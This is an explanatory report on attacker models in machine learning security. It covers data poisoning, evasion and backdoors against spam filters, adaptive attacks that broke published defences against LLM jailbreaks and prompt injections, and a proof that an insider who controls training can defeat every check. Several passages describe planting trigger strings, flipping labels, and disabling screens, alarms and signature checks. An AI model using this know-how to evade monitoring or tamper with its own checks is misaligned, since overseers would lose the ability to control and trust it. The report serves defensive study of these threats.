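# Omniscient and omnipotent attackers in machine learning security, and why no defence stops a fully informed insider

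## What is an omniscient or omnipotent attacker?

Machine learning security, often called adversarial machine learning, studies how systems that learn from data behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. Researchers in the field describe the attacker they have in mind before they test or prove anything, and the two idealised extremes are the omniscient attacker and the omnipotent attacker. An omniscient attacker knows the learning algorithm, the training data, the parameters of the finished model and the defences around it. An omnipotent attacker can make any change to the data, the training process or the resulting model. An attacker can know a great deal but be able to change very little, or the reverse. Analysts have to state separately each time whether an omniscient attacker also knows the defender's secret keys and random choices.

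### A spam filter and three ways to attack it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter is a familiar one: it takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". Its makers do not write the sorting rule by hand. They collect a training set of messages that already carry the right labels, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write a common form of the procedure as choosing the rule f that minimises

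Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the training messages x and their labels y. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, ρ measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. The filter then applies f to new, unlabelled messages. This step assumes stationarity, which means that new messages come from the same distribution as the training messages. An attacker can break this assumption by tampering with the training messages or the new ones.

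Poisoning is tampering with the training messages. Suppose a simple filter scores each word by the share of training messages containing it that were spam. The word "invoice" has appeared in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. An attacker sends ninety junk messages containing "invoice", the user marks them as spam, the filter retrains, and the score rises to 90%. Real invoices start landing in the spam folder. In the Berkeley dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) built attacks of this kind on the open-source filter SpamBayes by filling messages with a whole dictionary of words. Nelson points out that careful labelling doesn't protect against these attacks, because the messages really are spam and the user labels them correctly.

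In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the message rather than the trained filter. A spammer who writes "V1@gra" for "Viagra" hopes that the filter won't recognise the misspelling but the reader will. If people can barely read the disguised message, it sells less.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs the attacker can produce. For example, someone who can get messages labelled "legitimate" into a spam filter's training set might add the same meaningless string of characters to a few hundred of them. The filter learns to treat the string as a strong sign of legitimate mail, so later spam that carries it gets through. The filter works much as before on ordinary messages, so testing it on them may not reveal the backdoor.

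### Describing an attacker

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. This report takes that three-part form from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). If the analyst writes the goal as a quantity to maximise, and the knowledge and capability as constraints, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem. The defender can solve it before an attacker does, test the system against the resulting attack, and repeat the process for a better-informed or stronger attacker.

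Barreno and colleagues had earlier sorted attacks along three axes. The first is influence. Causative attacks, such as poisoning, change the training data, while exploratory attacks, such as evasion, target the trained model without changing it. The second is the security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the classifier, and an availability attack makes it block so much legitimate input that it becomes unreliable. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on a single message to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages. In one of their examples, a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts words and ignores their order cannot tell the two apart, so once it has retrained on the harmless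 version as legitimate mail, the pitch can get through. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's answers to infer confidential information.

The influence axis is too coarse to distinguish an omnipotent attacker from an ordinary one. A spammer who slips one message into the training set and an insider who writes the whole set are both causative. Barreno and colleagues treat the share of the training data that the attacker controls as a further limitation to specify. They find it difficult to see how the learner could learn anything useful if the attacker controls all of it, though they add that some learning strategies would make even this attacker's task harder. Their taxonomy also has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. They assume by default that the attacker knows the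 training algorithm and, in many cases, something about the training data.

The checklist of Biggio and colleagues is finer on both counts. An attacker may know any of five things:

- the training set, or part of it
- the feature representation, meaning how a real email becomes the list of numbers that the algorithm works on
- the learning algorithm and the form of its decision rule
- the parameters of the trained classifier, such as the weight it puts on each word
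- feedback from the classifier in use, such as the labels it gives to messages the attacker sends

On the side of capability, the analyst has to specify four kinds of manipulation:

- whether the attacker can alter training data, test data (the inputs that the finished model classifies) or both
- whether, and how far, the attack shifts the proportions of the classes, here of spam to legitimate mail
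- which samples the attacker can modify in each class, and how many
- which features of a sample the attacker can modify, and in what way

A spammer fully controls the text of a message but not its route, its exact arrival time or the information that mail relays add.

"Perfect knowledge" can be narrower than omniscience. In the evasion study that Biggio and colleagues report, an attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features and the classifier's decision function but not the training set. That is enough, because the decision function alone determines which altered inputs will evade detection. An omniscient attacker has all five items on the checklist and also knows any defences around the classifier, which the checklist does not mention.

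The official American vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the latest edition of a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers generative systems, such as chatbots, separately from predictive ones, such as spam filters. It divides attacks on predictive systems into three types by how much the attacker knows. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including its defences. Black-box attackers know almost nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge and may, for instance, know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

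The same taxonomy lists six capabilities. Attackers may control a subset of the training data, the model's parameters, the test data, or the source code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and any third-party libraries. They may also have query access, which Biggio and colleagues had counted as a source of knowledge. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which attackers can insert training samples but cannot choose their labels. A backdoor usually requires two of these capabilities, because the attacker has to put the pattern into both the training data and the later input. Control of the source code can also let an attacker plant a backdoor, particularly when the owner of a model pays an outside firm to train it.

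Control of code and parameters is the important addition, because attackers in the two older schemes work only through data. An omnipotent attacker has every power on the NIST list, with no limit on any of them or on labels.

### Knowledge and power on two axes

Attackers vary in how much they know and how much they can change. Attacks on a spam filter can illustrate each combination of high and low knowledge and control.

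| | Little power | Much power |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge | An outsider who guesses at misspellings and keeps those that get through | A clerk who can alter the labels on training messages but knows nothing of the model |
| Much knowledge | An outsider who has read the filter's code | The fully informed insider |

The outsider who has read the code is close to the attacker in Nelson's study of SpamBayes, a spam filter whose source code anyone can download. This attacker can write any text in the body of a message but cannot alter the headers, and in most of the attacks the messages enter the training set only as spam. Reading the code does not make the attacker omniscient, because the word scores also depend on the victim's mail. An outsider who also got a copy of that mail could train an identical filter and read every score. They would then be omniscient, as long as the filter used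 no secret key or random choice, but they could still only send email.

The clerk can do things that no spammer can. Nelson lists some of the extra powers an insider may have: changing labels, adding examples of legitimate mail as well as spam, inserting data without composing a real message, and bypassing a screen that checks training messages for harmful effects. The clerk could do damage without any statistics by relabelling a rival firm's messages as spam. But they cannot work out how many labels to change, and they cannot edit the training program or the parameters, so their power is large only compared with an outsider's.

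The last case is the fully informed insider, who knows everything about the system, including its keys and random choices, and controls both its training data and its training process. This person can rewrite the training set, alter the training program, overwrite the finished parameters and switch off the screening. Both proof and experience show that no defence inside the system can stop them.

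The scales of knowledge and power are not quite independent. An attacker who replaces the whole training set and the model knows what they have put there, so power near its maximum brings knowledge with it. Knowledge does not bring power in the same way, because an outsider can read everything and still lack permission to change a file.

An insider has some access to a system, but that access can be very narrow. Huang and colleagues observe that many users of web-based mail services may be malicious and may mislabel messages on purpose, which they class as a type of insider threat. Such a user has a legitimate account and can report spam, but doesn't know how the filter works. An engineer may maintain the training code but not be allowed to read customers' mail. An administrator may be able to read all the mail but not change the model. None of these people is omniscient or omnipotent, and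 most insiders in a large organisation are more like them than like an attacker who is both. In 2010, Nelson drew a similar distinction between an insider with complete control, who could destroy the system but should be easy to identify, and a covert insider with privileged information, whom he found more interesting. He knew of no research at that time on insider threats in adversarial learning.

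### Early uses of the words

Early writers did not distinguish an attacker's knowledge from its power. In his 2005 master's thesis, which the dissertation summarises, Nelson analysed a detector that accepts as normal anything within a fixed radius of the average of its past data. He used "omnipotent" to mean that the attacker knows the detector's state, its policies and how retraining will change it, which is omniscience. He separately assumed that the attacker controls all new training data once the attack has begun.

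This attacker was still not omnipotent in the strict sense, because the detector never discarded its old data and trained only on points that it already accepted as normal. Nelson proved that, under these two limits, moving the centre of the accepted region by k radii takes at least N(eᵏ − 1) attack points, where N is the number of points in the original data. With 1,000 original points, a shift of one radius takes about 1,700 attack points and a shift of five radii about 147,000. Nelson acknowledged that the retraining policy and the attacker's control of all new data were unrealistic, and that a detector this hard to shift is also slow to follow legitimate change in the data.

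The dissertation uses "omnipotent" in two ways. It describes its experiments as ranging from a "worst-case omnipotent adversary" to opponents with less information and fewer resources. Yet even the strongest attackers in those experiments have limited resources. One can put every possible word into an email but supplies only a small percentage of the training messages. Another, attacking a detector of unusual network traffic, knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, but can add only a limited volume of its own. "Worst-case omnipotent" here means something like the best attack possible within those limits. Elsewhere, Nelson uses "omnipotent limitless adversary" to mean one with unbounded power, and says that studying such an adversary reveals little about how a system performs against realistic attackers.

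A year later, Huang and colleagues, including Nelson, went back to using "omnipotent" to describe what an attacker knows. Their "omnipotent adversary" completely knows the algorithm, the feature space and the data, and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly. Later works have clearer terms for this. Biggio and colleagues use "perfect knowledge", and the NIST taxonomy uses "white-box". Neither includes unlimited power in its list of attacker capabilities.

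## Why let the attacker know everything but not do everything?

Researchers who test a defence usually let the attacker know how it works, and often let the attacker see the model's parameters, but they limit what the attacker can change. They allow the knowledge because a defender can rarely be sure of keeping a design secret and cannot make an attacker forget it, so a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail without warning. They limit the changes because an attacker with unlimited power would defeat every defence, and a test that every defence fails cannot show which of them is better.

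### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They say evaluators should assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. They make the same assumption for black-box attackers, because they think it unreasonable to expect the defence algorithm to stay secret. Security researchers call relying on such secrecy "security through obscurity".

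Secrets leak in ordinary ways. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a face-recognition service whose training data and code anyone could obtain through a misconfigured web service. It also describes an antivirus product sold to home users, so anyone could get a copy and take it apart.

An outsider can also learn about a model by watching what it does. In another of their cases, outsiders noticed information that a commercial spam filter added to emails, built a copy of the filter from it, and used the copy to work out how to get past the original. Barreno and colleagues report a proof by Lowd and Meek about linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message. An attacker who knows the features and starts with one message of each class can find the message that best suits them among those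 that get through. The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Real services can be harder to attack. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that query-only attacks on commercial image classifiers worked less well than earlier studies had suggested, some of which had reported success rates above 95%.

Full knowledge also gives the tester something definite to calculate. Carlini and colleagues write the damage from the worst permitted evasion attack as

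E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

For each input x with true label y, the attacker picks the altered version x′ within distance ε of x that causes the largest loss ℓ. The formula averages this loss over inputs. An attacker who knows the model can search for the worst x′ directly, while one who doesn't may never find it. Biggio and colleagues accept that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic, but point out that it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack. Random testing gives no such bound. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

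The bound depends on finding the worst x′, which testers can seldom compute exactly. They use approximate methods instead, and if these miss it, the defence looks stronger than it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) offer a partial check in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A better-informed attacker can always imitate a less-informed one, so if a defence scores higher against the better-informed attacker, which they call "hardness inversion", the test must have missed an attack.

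### Retesting defences against informed attackers

Defences often look much weaker once the attacker takes them into account. Many automated attacks use the model's parameters to calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven of them. Some defences only made the gradients useless to standard attacks, so an attacker who searched in another way could still find the model's errors.

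The same thing has since happened with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 recent defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

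In these retests, the attackers gained both knowledge of the defence and a large amount of computing power. Nasr and colleagues did this deliberately, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how little computing it would take. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the damage came from knowledge alone.

The effect can be smaller. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied attackers who infer from a language model's vocabulary whether particular data was used to build the model. Removing the most revealing entries from the vocabulary cut an unadapted attacker's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once the attacker knew about the removal and looked for different traces, the score rose to 0.694, because the defence had hidden part of the signal without removing it.

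A defence can survive full disclosure if it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system that controls which actions a language model may take. The attackers had different amounts of information, up to a "maximally-informed insider", and none of them could authorise an action or redirect an operation. The insider attacked by writing malicious text and could not change the program that enforces these controls.

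### Where omniscience stops

Even Kerckhoffs let the defender keep a key. Analysts who grant "full knowledge" may mean any of three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **Design:** the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the features and the way the defence works.
- **Data and parameters:** the attacker also has the training set and the numbers inside the trained model.
- **Secrets:** the attacker also has the defender's keys and knows the random choices that the system makes as it runs.

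*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes that its strongest attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not the model's parameters, and may query the defended system for up to ten rounds. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests in which the attacker also knows the parameters. They still allow the defender a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

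A random number that the system draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. A fixed random number that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Parameters and training data also meet the conditions poorly. A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but it has to retrain the model to replace leaked parameters, and each answer the model gives reveals something about them. Barreno and colleagues add that training data has to resemble the real world, which makes it hard to keep completely secret.

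A defender can benefit from keeping random choices secret. Barreno and colleagues describe Anagram, a detector of network intrusions that checks randomly chosen parts of each packet of data as well as the whole. An attacker who doesn't know which parts it will check has to make all of them look normal. But *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can also make a system more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying. Suppose a spam message has a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt because the filter draws new random numbers every time. A spammer who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. A filter without randomness that blocked it the first time would block it every time.

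Testers stop before the third level when a defence uses a key, because anyone with the key can do whatever its owner can. At that level every such defence would fail, so the test could not distinguish a good cipher from a bad one. Cryptographers limit the attacker's computing power for a similar reason, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could break most ciphers by trying every key. Nasr and colleagues accept a defence if breaking it would take calculations far beyond current technology, but not if a cluster of commodity processors can break it in 24 hours.

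### Why unlimited power makes a test uninformative

An omnipotent attacker can make any change to the data, the training process and the model, so under the worst attack every design performs as badly as possible. A test against such an attacker therefore gives every design the same score, however good or bad the design is. A buyer cannot use that result to choose between two spam filters, and a mail provider cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on better labelling or better screening.

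Carlini and colleagues note that such an attacker could alter the parameters directly, cause errors in the data processing or plant a backdoor. A defence against evasion is not meant to stop any of these. They also want claims about defences to be falsifiable. If a developer calls a filter "secure" without specifying the attacker, a critic can either refute the claim trivially or not refute it at all. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a trivial refutation, in which an attacker who may retrain an image classifier retrains it to be inaccurate.

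Testing against a limited attacker helps a designer tell good designs from bad ones. Barreno and colleagues tried dictionary messages like Nelson's on SpamBayes, with the attack making up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages. Under the strongest version of this attack, the filter recognised only 4.6% of legitimate mail. They then added a screen that rejects a training message if including it causes many more errors on a set of test messages, and the filter recognised 95%. The screen helped much less when the attacker targeted one particular email and knew every word in it, raising the share of targeted emails classified as legitimate from 0% to only 21%. These results show where the screen works and where it needs improvement. If the attacker had written the whole inbox, including the screen's test messages, the designer would have had nothing to compare.

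Barreno and colleagues mostly leave aside the case of full control because they find it "difficult to see how the learner can learn anything useful" there. Instead, they "primarily examine intermediate cases" and ask how much influence an attacker needs to defeat the learner. A designer can compare that amount with the influence a real spammer could have.

They also say that, when in doubt, they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. That is sensible, but, as they point out, changes that protect a learner against the worst case usually make it less effective on average. Their screen increased training time about a hundredfold in an unoptimised trial. Preparing for an attacker who can do anything would have even greater drawbacks, and the filter would fail anyway.

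They suggest a method called prediction with expert advice for defending against an attacker who controls all the training data. The learner combines the predictions of several ready-made classifiers, the "experts", instead of learning a rule from the corrupted data. It gives more weight to experts that have done well so far. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best expert in hindsight. In some versions of the method, the average regret per round approaches zero over time, even if the attacker chooses the data in every round. If the best spam expert is wrong 5% of the time, the combined filter will eventually be wrong about 5% of the time.

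But if the best expert is wrong 60% of the time, the guarantee allows the combined filter to be just as bad. The learner also measures errors against the labels it receives, so a low error rate means little if those labels are false. And the guarantee covers only an attacker who controls the data, not one who can also replace the experts or rewrite the rule for combining them.

### Do the chosen limits match real attackers?

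An informative test must limit the attacker's power, but that doesn't justify any particular limit. Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences against evasion used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may change it only by a small distance ε. Many of the papers justified this limit by saying that the attacker needs a change people won't notice.

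Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need such a change, and could not find a compelling example. Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with obvious cropping. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle pattern to stick on it. An attacker can even keep submitting unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many published defences made classifiers less accurate on unaltered inputs, which made this last attack easier.

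They also tested the best defence then available against small changes to images of handwritten digits. When they changed the background freely but left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. This suggests that the usual limits gave the attacker too little power.

Other critics say that the usual tests give the attacker too much knowledge. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and among the others they examined, they found tricks that had been in use for decades. They conclude that attackers choose the easiest method that works,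 and that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is therefore still worth having.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. Their sample could also have missed the attacks they were looking for, because it came from pages the detector was uncertain about, and an attacker with full knowledge might aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, for network intrusion detection, that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

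Raff and colleagues turn this scepticism into a calculation. Suppose that a classifier has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that all of these succeed. A hardened classifier defeats the attacks but loses accuracy z on all inputs. If every error costs the same, and hardening itself is free, the two are equally good when

z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening it is worthwhile only if doing so lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. For the average firm, Raff and colleagues put p close to zero for all white-box attacks and all poisoning. They argue that someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, a person who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could probably just alter the patient's record.

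They set these values by judgement rather than measurement. Two of their eight case studies are the leaked face-recognition data and the antivirus product that anyone could take apart. They recommend hardened models in such cases, where data has already been stolen or users have the model itself. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and firms that supply models to others. Full knowledge may be rare, but it is common enough for Kerckhoffs's principle to remain a reasonable rule for testing.

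Defenders of the standard tests reply that the tests were never meant to model a real attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats gradients as a shortcut for the tester. It assumes that a real attacker would follow a similar strategy without gradients, trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, a test with gradients quickly finds weaknesses that a patient attacker could find by trial and error.

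There is a similar argument for limiting the attacker to small changes. Carlini and colleagues agree that this limit does not match real threats well, but say that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A realistic attacker who can make every small change and some larger ones can do at least as much damage as one limited to small changes. The inference is weaker when the realistic attacker cannot make some of the small changes. A spammer, for example, has no control over the information that mail relays add.

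Abstract limits also isolate one property of the learner, which is how much its output can change when its input barely changes. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the 2018 critique with Gilmer and colleagues, had helped introduce the small-change test as a toy problem that would be easy to score. He hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. The critique reports that they had not, although Goodfellow still considered the test useful for basic research. Raff and colleagues also value laboratory attacks for the insight they give into what models learn, but do not expect them to make deployed systems safer.

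Research on language models has no agreed limit on what an attacker can do. Rando and colleagues note that attackers in these studies may write any input, and in some studies may retrain the model. They say this makes it much harder to compare defences or tell whether the field is making progress. Even the problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved, but researchers can at least measure their progress on it.

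### Leaving an attacker out of a proof

A security proof shows that a system's performance is at least some value r under every attack in a set A. It does not cover attacks outside A or rule out that someone will attempt them. Carlini and colleagues apply the same distinction to experiments. They do not count a defence as broken if the attack exceeds the defence's stated limits, because its developers never claimed to stop such an attack. They still consider the result important, because it may show that the defence has little practical use.

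Anyone who claims that no such attacker exists needs evidence about people and organisations. Raff and colleagues make a similar claim when they put the probability of white-box poisoning near zero for the average firm, and their estimate could be wrong for a particular firm.

The SpamBayes screen judges each new message using older messages that are assumed to be clean. Barreno and colleagues could leave out anyone able to rewrite those older messages and still measure correctly how well the screen works against outsiders. But a mail provider that installs the screen has to find out which staff can edit the older messages, and whether any of them can also change the training program, since that person could switch the screen off.

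## Why does every defence fail against an insider who controls training?

A mail provider may screen its training messages, test the finished filter and set an alarm for strange behaviour, and still have one employee who can edit all three defences. Researchers usually state without proof that no defence can stop such an insider. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, call it "somewhat obvious" that an unbounded attacker can make a learner learn any function, so they limit the attacker in every training attack they discuss. Nelson calls learning against an unlimited attacker "futile". The proof is only a few lines long, and it shows what a defender must lack for the insider to be sure of winning.

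### Two worlds with one training set

Suppose the insider controls all the training data but cannot alter the training program, which works as intended. Imagine two worlds in which each message is equally common, but every message that is spam in world 1 is legitimate in world 2, and vice versa. The insider supplies the same training set in both worlds, and it can contain anything.

The learner receives identical data in the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. If it makes no random choices, it produces the same filter. If it does make random choices, they follow the same probabilities, so the filter labels each message x as spam with the same probability p(x) in both worlds. When x is spam in world 1, the filter gets it wrong there with probability 1 − p(x), and gets it wrong in world 2 with probability p(x). These add up to 1, and they also do so when x is legitimate in world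 1. Averaging over all messages gives

error rate in world 1 + error rate in world 2 = 1

The filter's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

For example, suppose only four messages ever arrive, all equally often. Some learner trains a filter on the insider's training set, and the filter labels each message "spam" with the probability in the fourth column.

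| Message | World 1 | World 2 | Chance of "spam" | Error in world 1 | Error in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Invoice attached" | legitimate | spam | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| "Cheap watches" | spam | legitimate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| "Lunch on Friday?" | legitimate | spam | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| "You have won" | spam | legitimate | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | | | | 25% | 75% |

This filter does fairly well in world 1 and badly in world 2. A different learner could move errors from one world to the other, but the total would stay the same. The best error rate any learner can guarantee in both worlds is 50%, which a filter can achieve by ignoring the data and tossing a coin for each message. The result is worse with more classes. For ten handwritten digits, the same argument uses ten worlds, each shifting every label one place further than the last, and in at least one of them the classifier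 is right no more than 10% of the time.

Any defence that works by processing the training data counts as part of the learner, so the proof covers it too. The SpamBayes screen is an example, because Barreno and colleagues draw its test messages from the initial training data. If the insider wrote that data, the test messages are the same in both worlds, and so are the screen's decisions. The insider can even make the screen reject honest messages by reversing the labels on the test messages, because training on an honest message then makes the classifier do worse on them.

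The proof doesn't depend on the insider's knowledge, so it holds even if the insider doesn't know the learning algorithm and the provider keeps its random choices secret. But the proof only rules out a guarantee. It doesn't show that the filter will be wrong half the time in whichever world is real. To make the filter fail in that world, the insider needs to know the correct labels and roughly how the learner responds to data. If the learner fits whatever it receives, the insider can reverse every label and the filter will get nearly everything wrong. A learner that ignored its training data would be immune to this attack, but it would also learn nothing from honest data.

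An insider may prefer to do less damage. Suppose two worlds are identical except that messages from one bank are legitimate in world 1 and spam in world 2. The filter's error rates on the bank's messages in the two worlds again add up to 1, even if it classifies all other mail correctly.

### Changing the program or the finished model

An insider who controls the training process doesn't need to poison the data, because they can change the learning algorithm directly. Papernot and colleagues call this "logic corruption" and distinguish it from adding or modifying training data. They say that anyone who can do it controls the model and is "very powerful and difficult to defend against". An insider who can also alter every defence is even harder to stop.

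The insider could add one line to the training program that reverses the labels after loading them, so an auditor who reads the stored data would find nothing wrong. The insider could also let honest training finish and then overwrite the parameters. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes a third attack, in which an insider edits the code that runs a finished customer-scoring model. The edited code checks for an absurd combination, a customer aged 0 who has lived at the same address for 99 years, and returns a favourable result for anyone who enters it. This attack doesn't require any change to the training data, the training program or the parameters.

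An insider who controls training can also do more harm than the two-worlds proof guarantees. If they know the correct label of every message, they can install a filter that always returns the opposite label, no matter how good the learner was.

A check on the model helps only if the insider cannot change the check. The insider can edit the screen to accept everything, edit the test to print an accuracy of 99%, and disconnect the alarm. The provider might add a second alarm that goes off when somebody disconnects the first, but the insider can disconnect that one too. However many checks a system has, if the insider can replace each with a program that always approves, the system behaves as if it had none. Extra checks do give the insider more work and more chances to make a mistake, which may matter a great deal with a real employee but not with the idealised insider, who has unlimited time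 and makes no mistakes.

Cryptography by itself doesn't stop an insider who controls training. A provider can attach a digital signature to the approved model and refuse to run any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops someone who can overwrite the file but doesn't have the signing key. A fully informed insider has the key and can sign an altered model, or can edit the program that checks signatures.

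An insider can therefore defeat a provider's defences by controlling either the data or the training process. Locking down the training program doesn't stop an insider who writes all the data, nor does guarding the data stop one who can overwrite the model.

### What the proof assumes

The impossibility rests on two premises:

- **Total control.** The insider chooses everything that could make the system behave differently in the two worlds. In the attack on data, this means everything that the learner receives about the correct labels. In the attack on the process, it means the model that runs and every check on it.
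- **No trusted reference.** The defender has no data, code, hardware or people that the defender knows the insider has not touched and that could reveal the correct labels or stop an altered model from running.

A trusted reference helps only if it is relevant to the attack. An honest training program on a secure computer doesn't help against poisoned data, because it does the same thing in both worlds. A designer's background knowledge can help. A designer who is sure that offers of cheap watches are spam has ruled out world 2 before training begins. If the designer can build this knowledge into the filter where the insider cannot edit it, the two-worlds proof no longer applies.

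Most poisoning attacks that researchers study also give the attacker less than total control. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) consider an attacker with only "append" permission, who can add new points to the training data but not alter existing ones. They observe that poisoning by injection makes sense for an attacker who lacks "write" permission, since someone who has it can manipulate the data directly. An attacker who can only append leaves the learner with some honest data, which may differ between the two worlds, so the proof does not cover that case.

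### What a few correct labels can do

Suppose the provider labels one message, "Cheap watches", itself and keeps the label where the insider cannot alter it. The message is spam in world 1 and legitimate in world 2, so the learner now receives different data in the two worlds and no longer has to behave identically in both. If it also knows that the worlds are exact opposites, it can work out every other label from this one and make no errors in either world.

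One label achieves this only because the example allowed just two worlds. Yes/no labels for four messages can take 2⁴ = 16 forms. Knowing one label leaves eight, and these fall into pairs that are exact opposites on the other three messages. In one world of each pair, the filter has an error rate of at least half on those three messages, or 3/8 of all mail. More generally, suppose that the provider knows the correct labels of k out of N equally common messages, and that nothing connects the label of one message to the label of another. Then no learner can guarantee an error rate below

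(N − k) / 2N

With 100 known labels and a million possible messages, this is 49.995%. To do better, the learner has to assume something about how messages resemble one another, or about which rules could be correct.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study learning from a large untrusted dataset and a few verified examples. They point out that if half the data is fake, the real and fake halves can look the same apart from a shift in their averages, so nobody can tell from the untrusted data alone which half is real. The learner can still produce a short list of candidate answers and use the verified examples to choose the right one. They expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

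A simple case shows why so few checks can be enough. Suppose one candidate filter makes no errors, and the provider wants to reject every bad filter, meaning one that is wrong on at least 10% of mail. Each bad filter passes 100 random checks with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one bad filter passes is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. With a million candidates, 166 checks keep that chance below 2.7%.

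But this works only if there is a good candidate to find. Charikar and colleagues' guarantees require some of the untrusted data to be real. The researchers note that without any assumption about the untrusted data, it cannot reduce the amount of trusted data the learner needs. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, similarly prove that a learner can find a simple threshold rule even when most of the people labelling its data are adversaries, provided that it can put some questions to a labeller who is always right. The remaining labellers may make random mistakes, but they cannot be adversaries. An insider who controls all the untrusted data can remove the honest part, and then the provider might as well learn from its trusted examples alone.

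A few correct labels are usually not enough to train a good filter, but they can expose a very bad one. A filter that is wrong half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten random checks. One that is wrong on 1% of mail has about a 5% chance of passing 300. These figures assume the provider draws the messages at random from real mail, hides them from the insider until the filter is final, and runs the test with a program the insider cannot edit. An insider who sees the 300 messages in advance can build a filter that gets them all right and everything else wrong.

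Even a properly run test is poor at detecting faults that affect only rare messages. If the filter blocks only mail from one small bank, or lets through only spam containing a string the insider chose, 300 random messages will probably include no example. The provider must also be able to act on the result. If the insider can install a different filter after the test, correct labels don't protect the provider, so it needs a person or machine outside the insider's control that can refuse to run the replacement.

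### Prediction with expert advice

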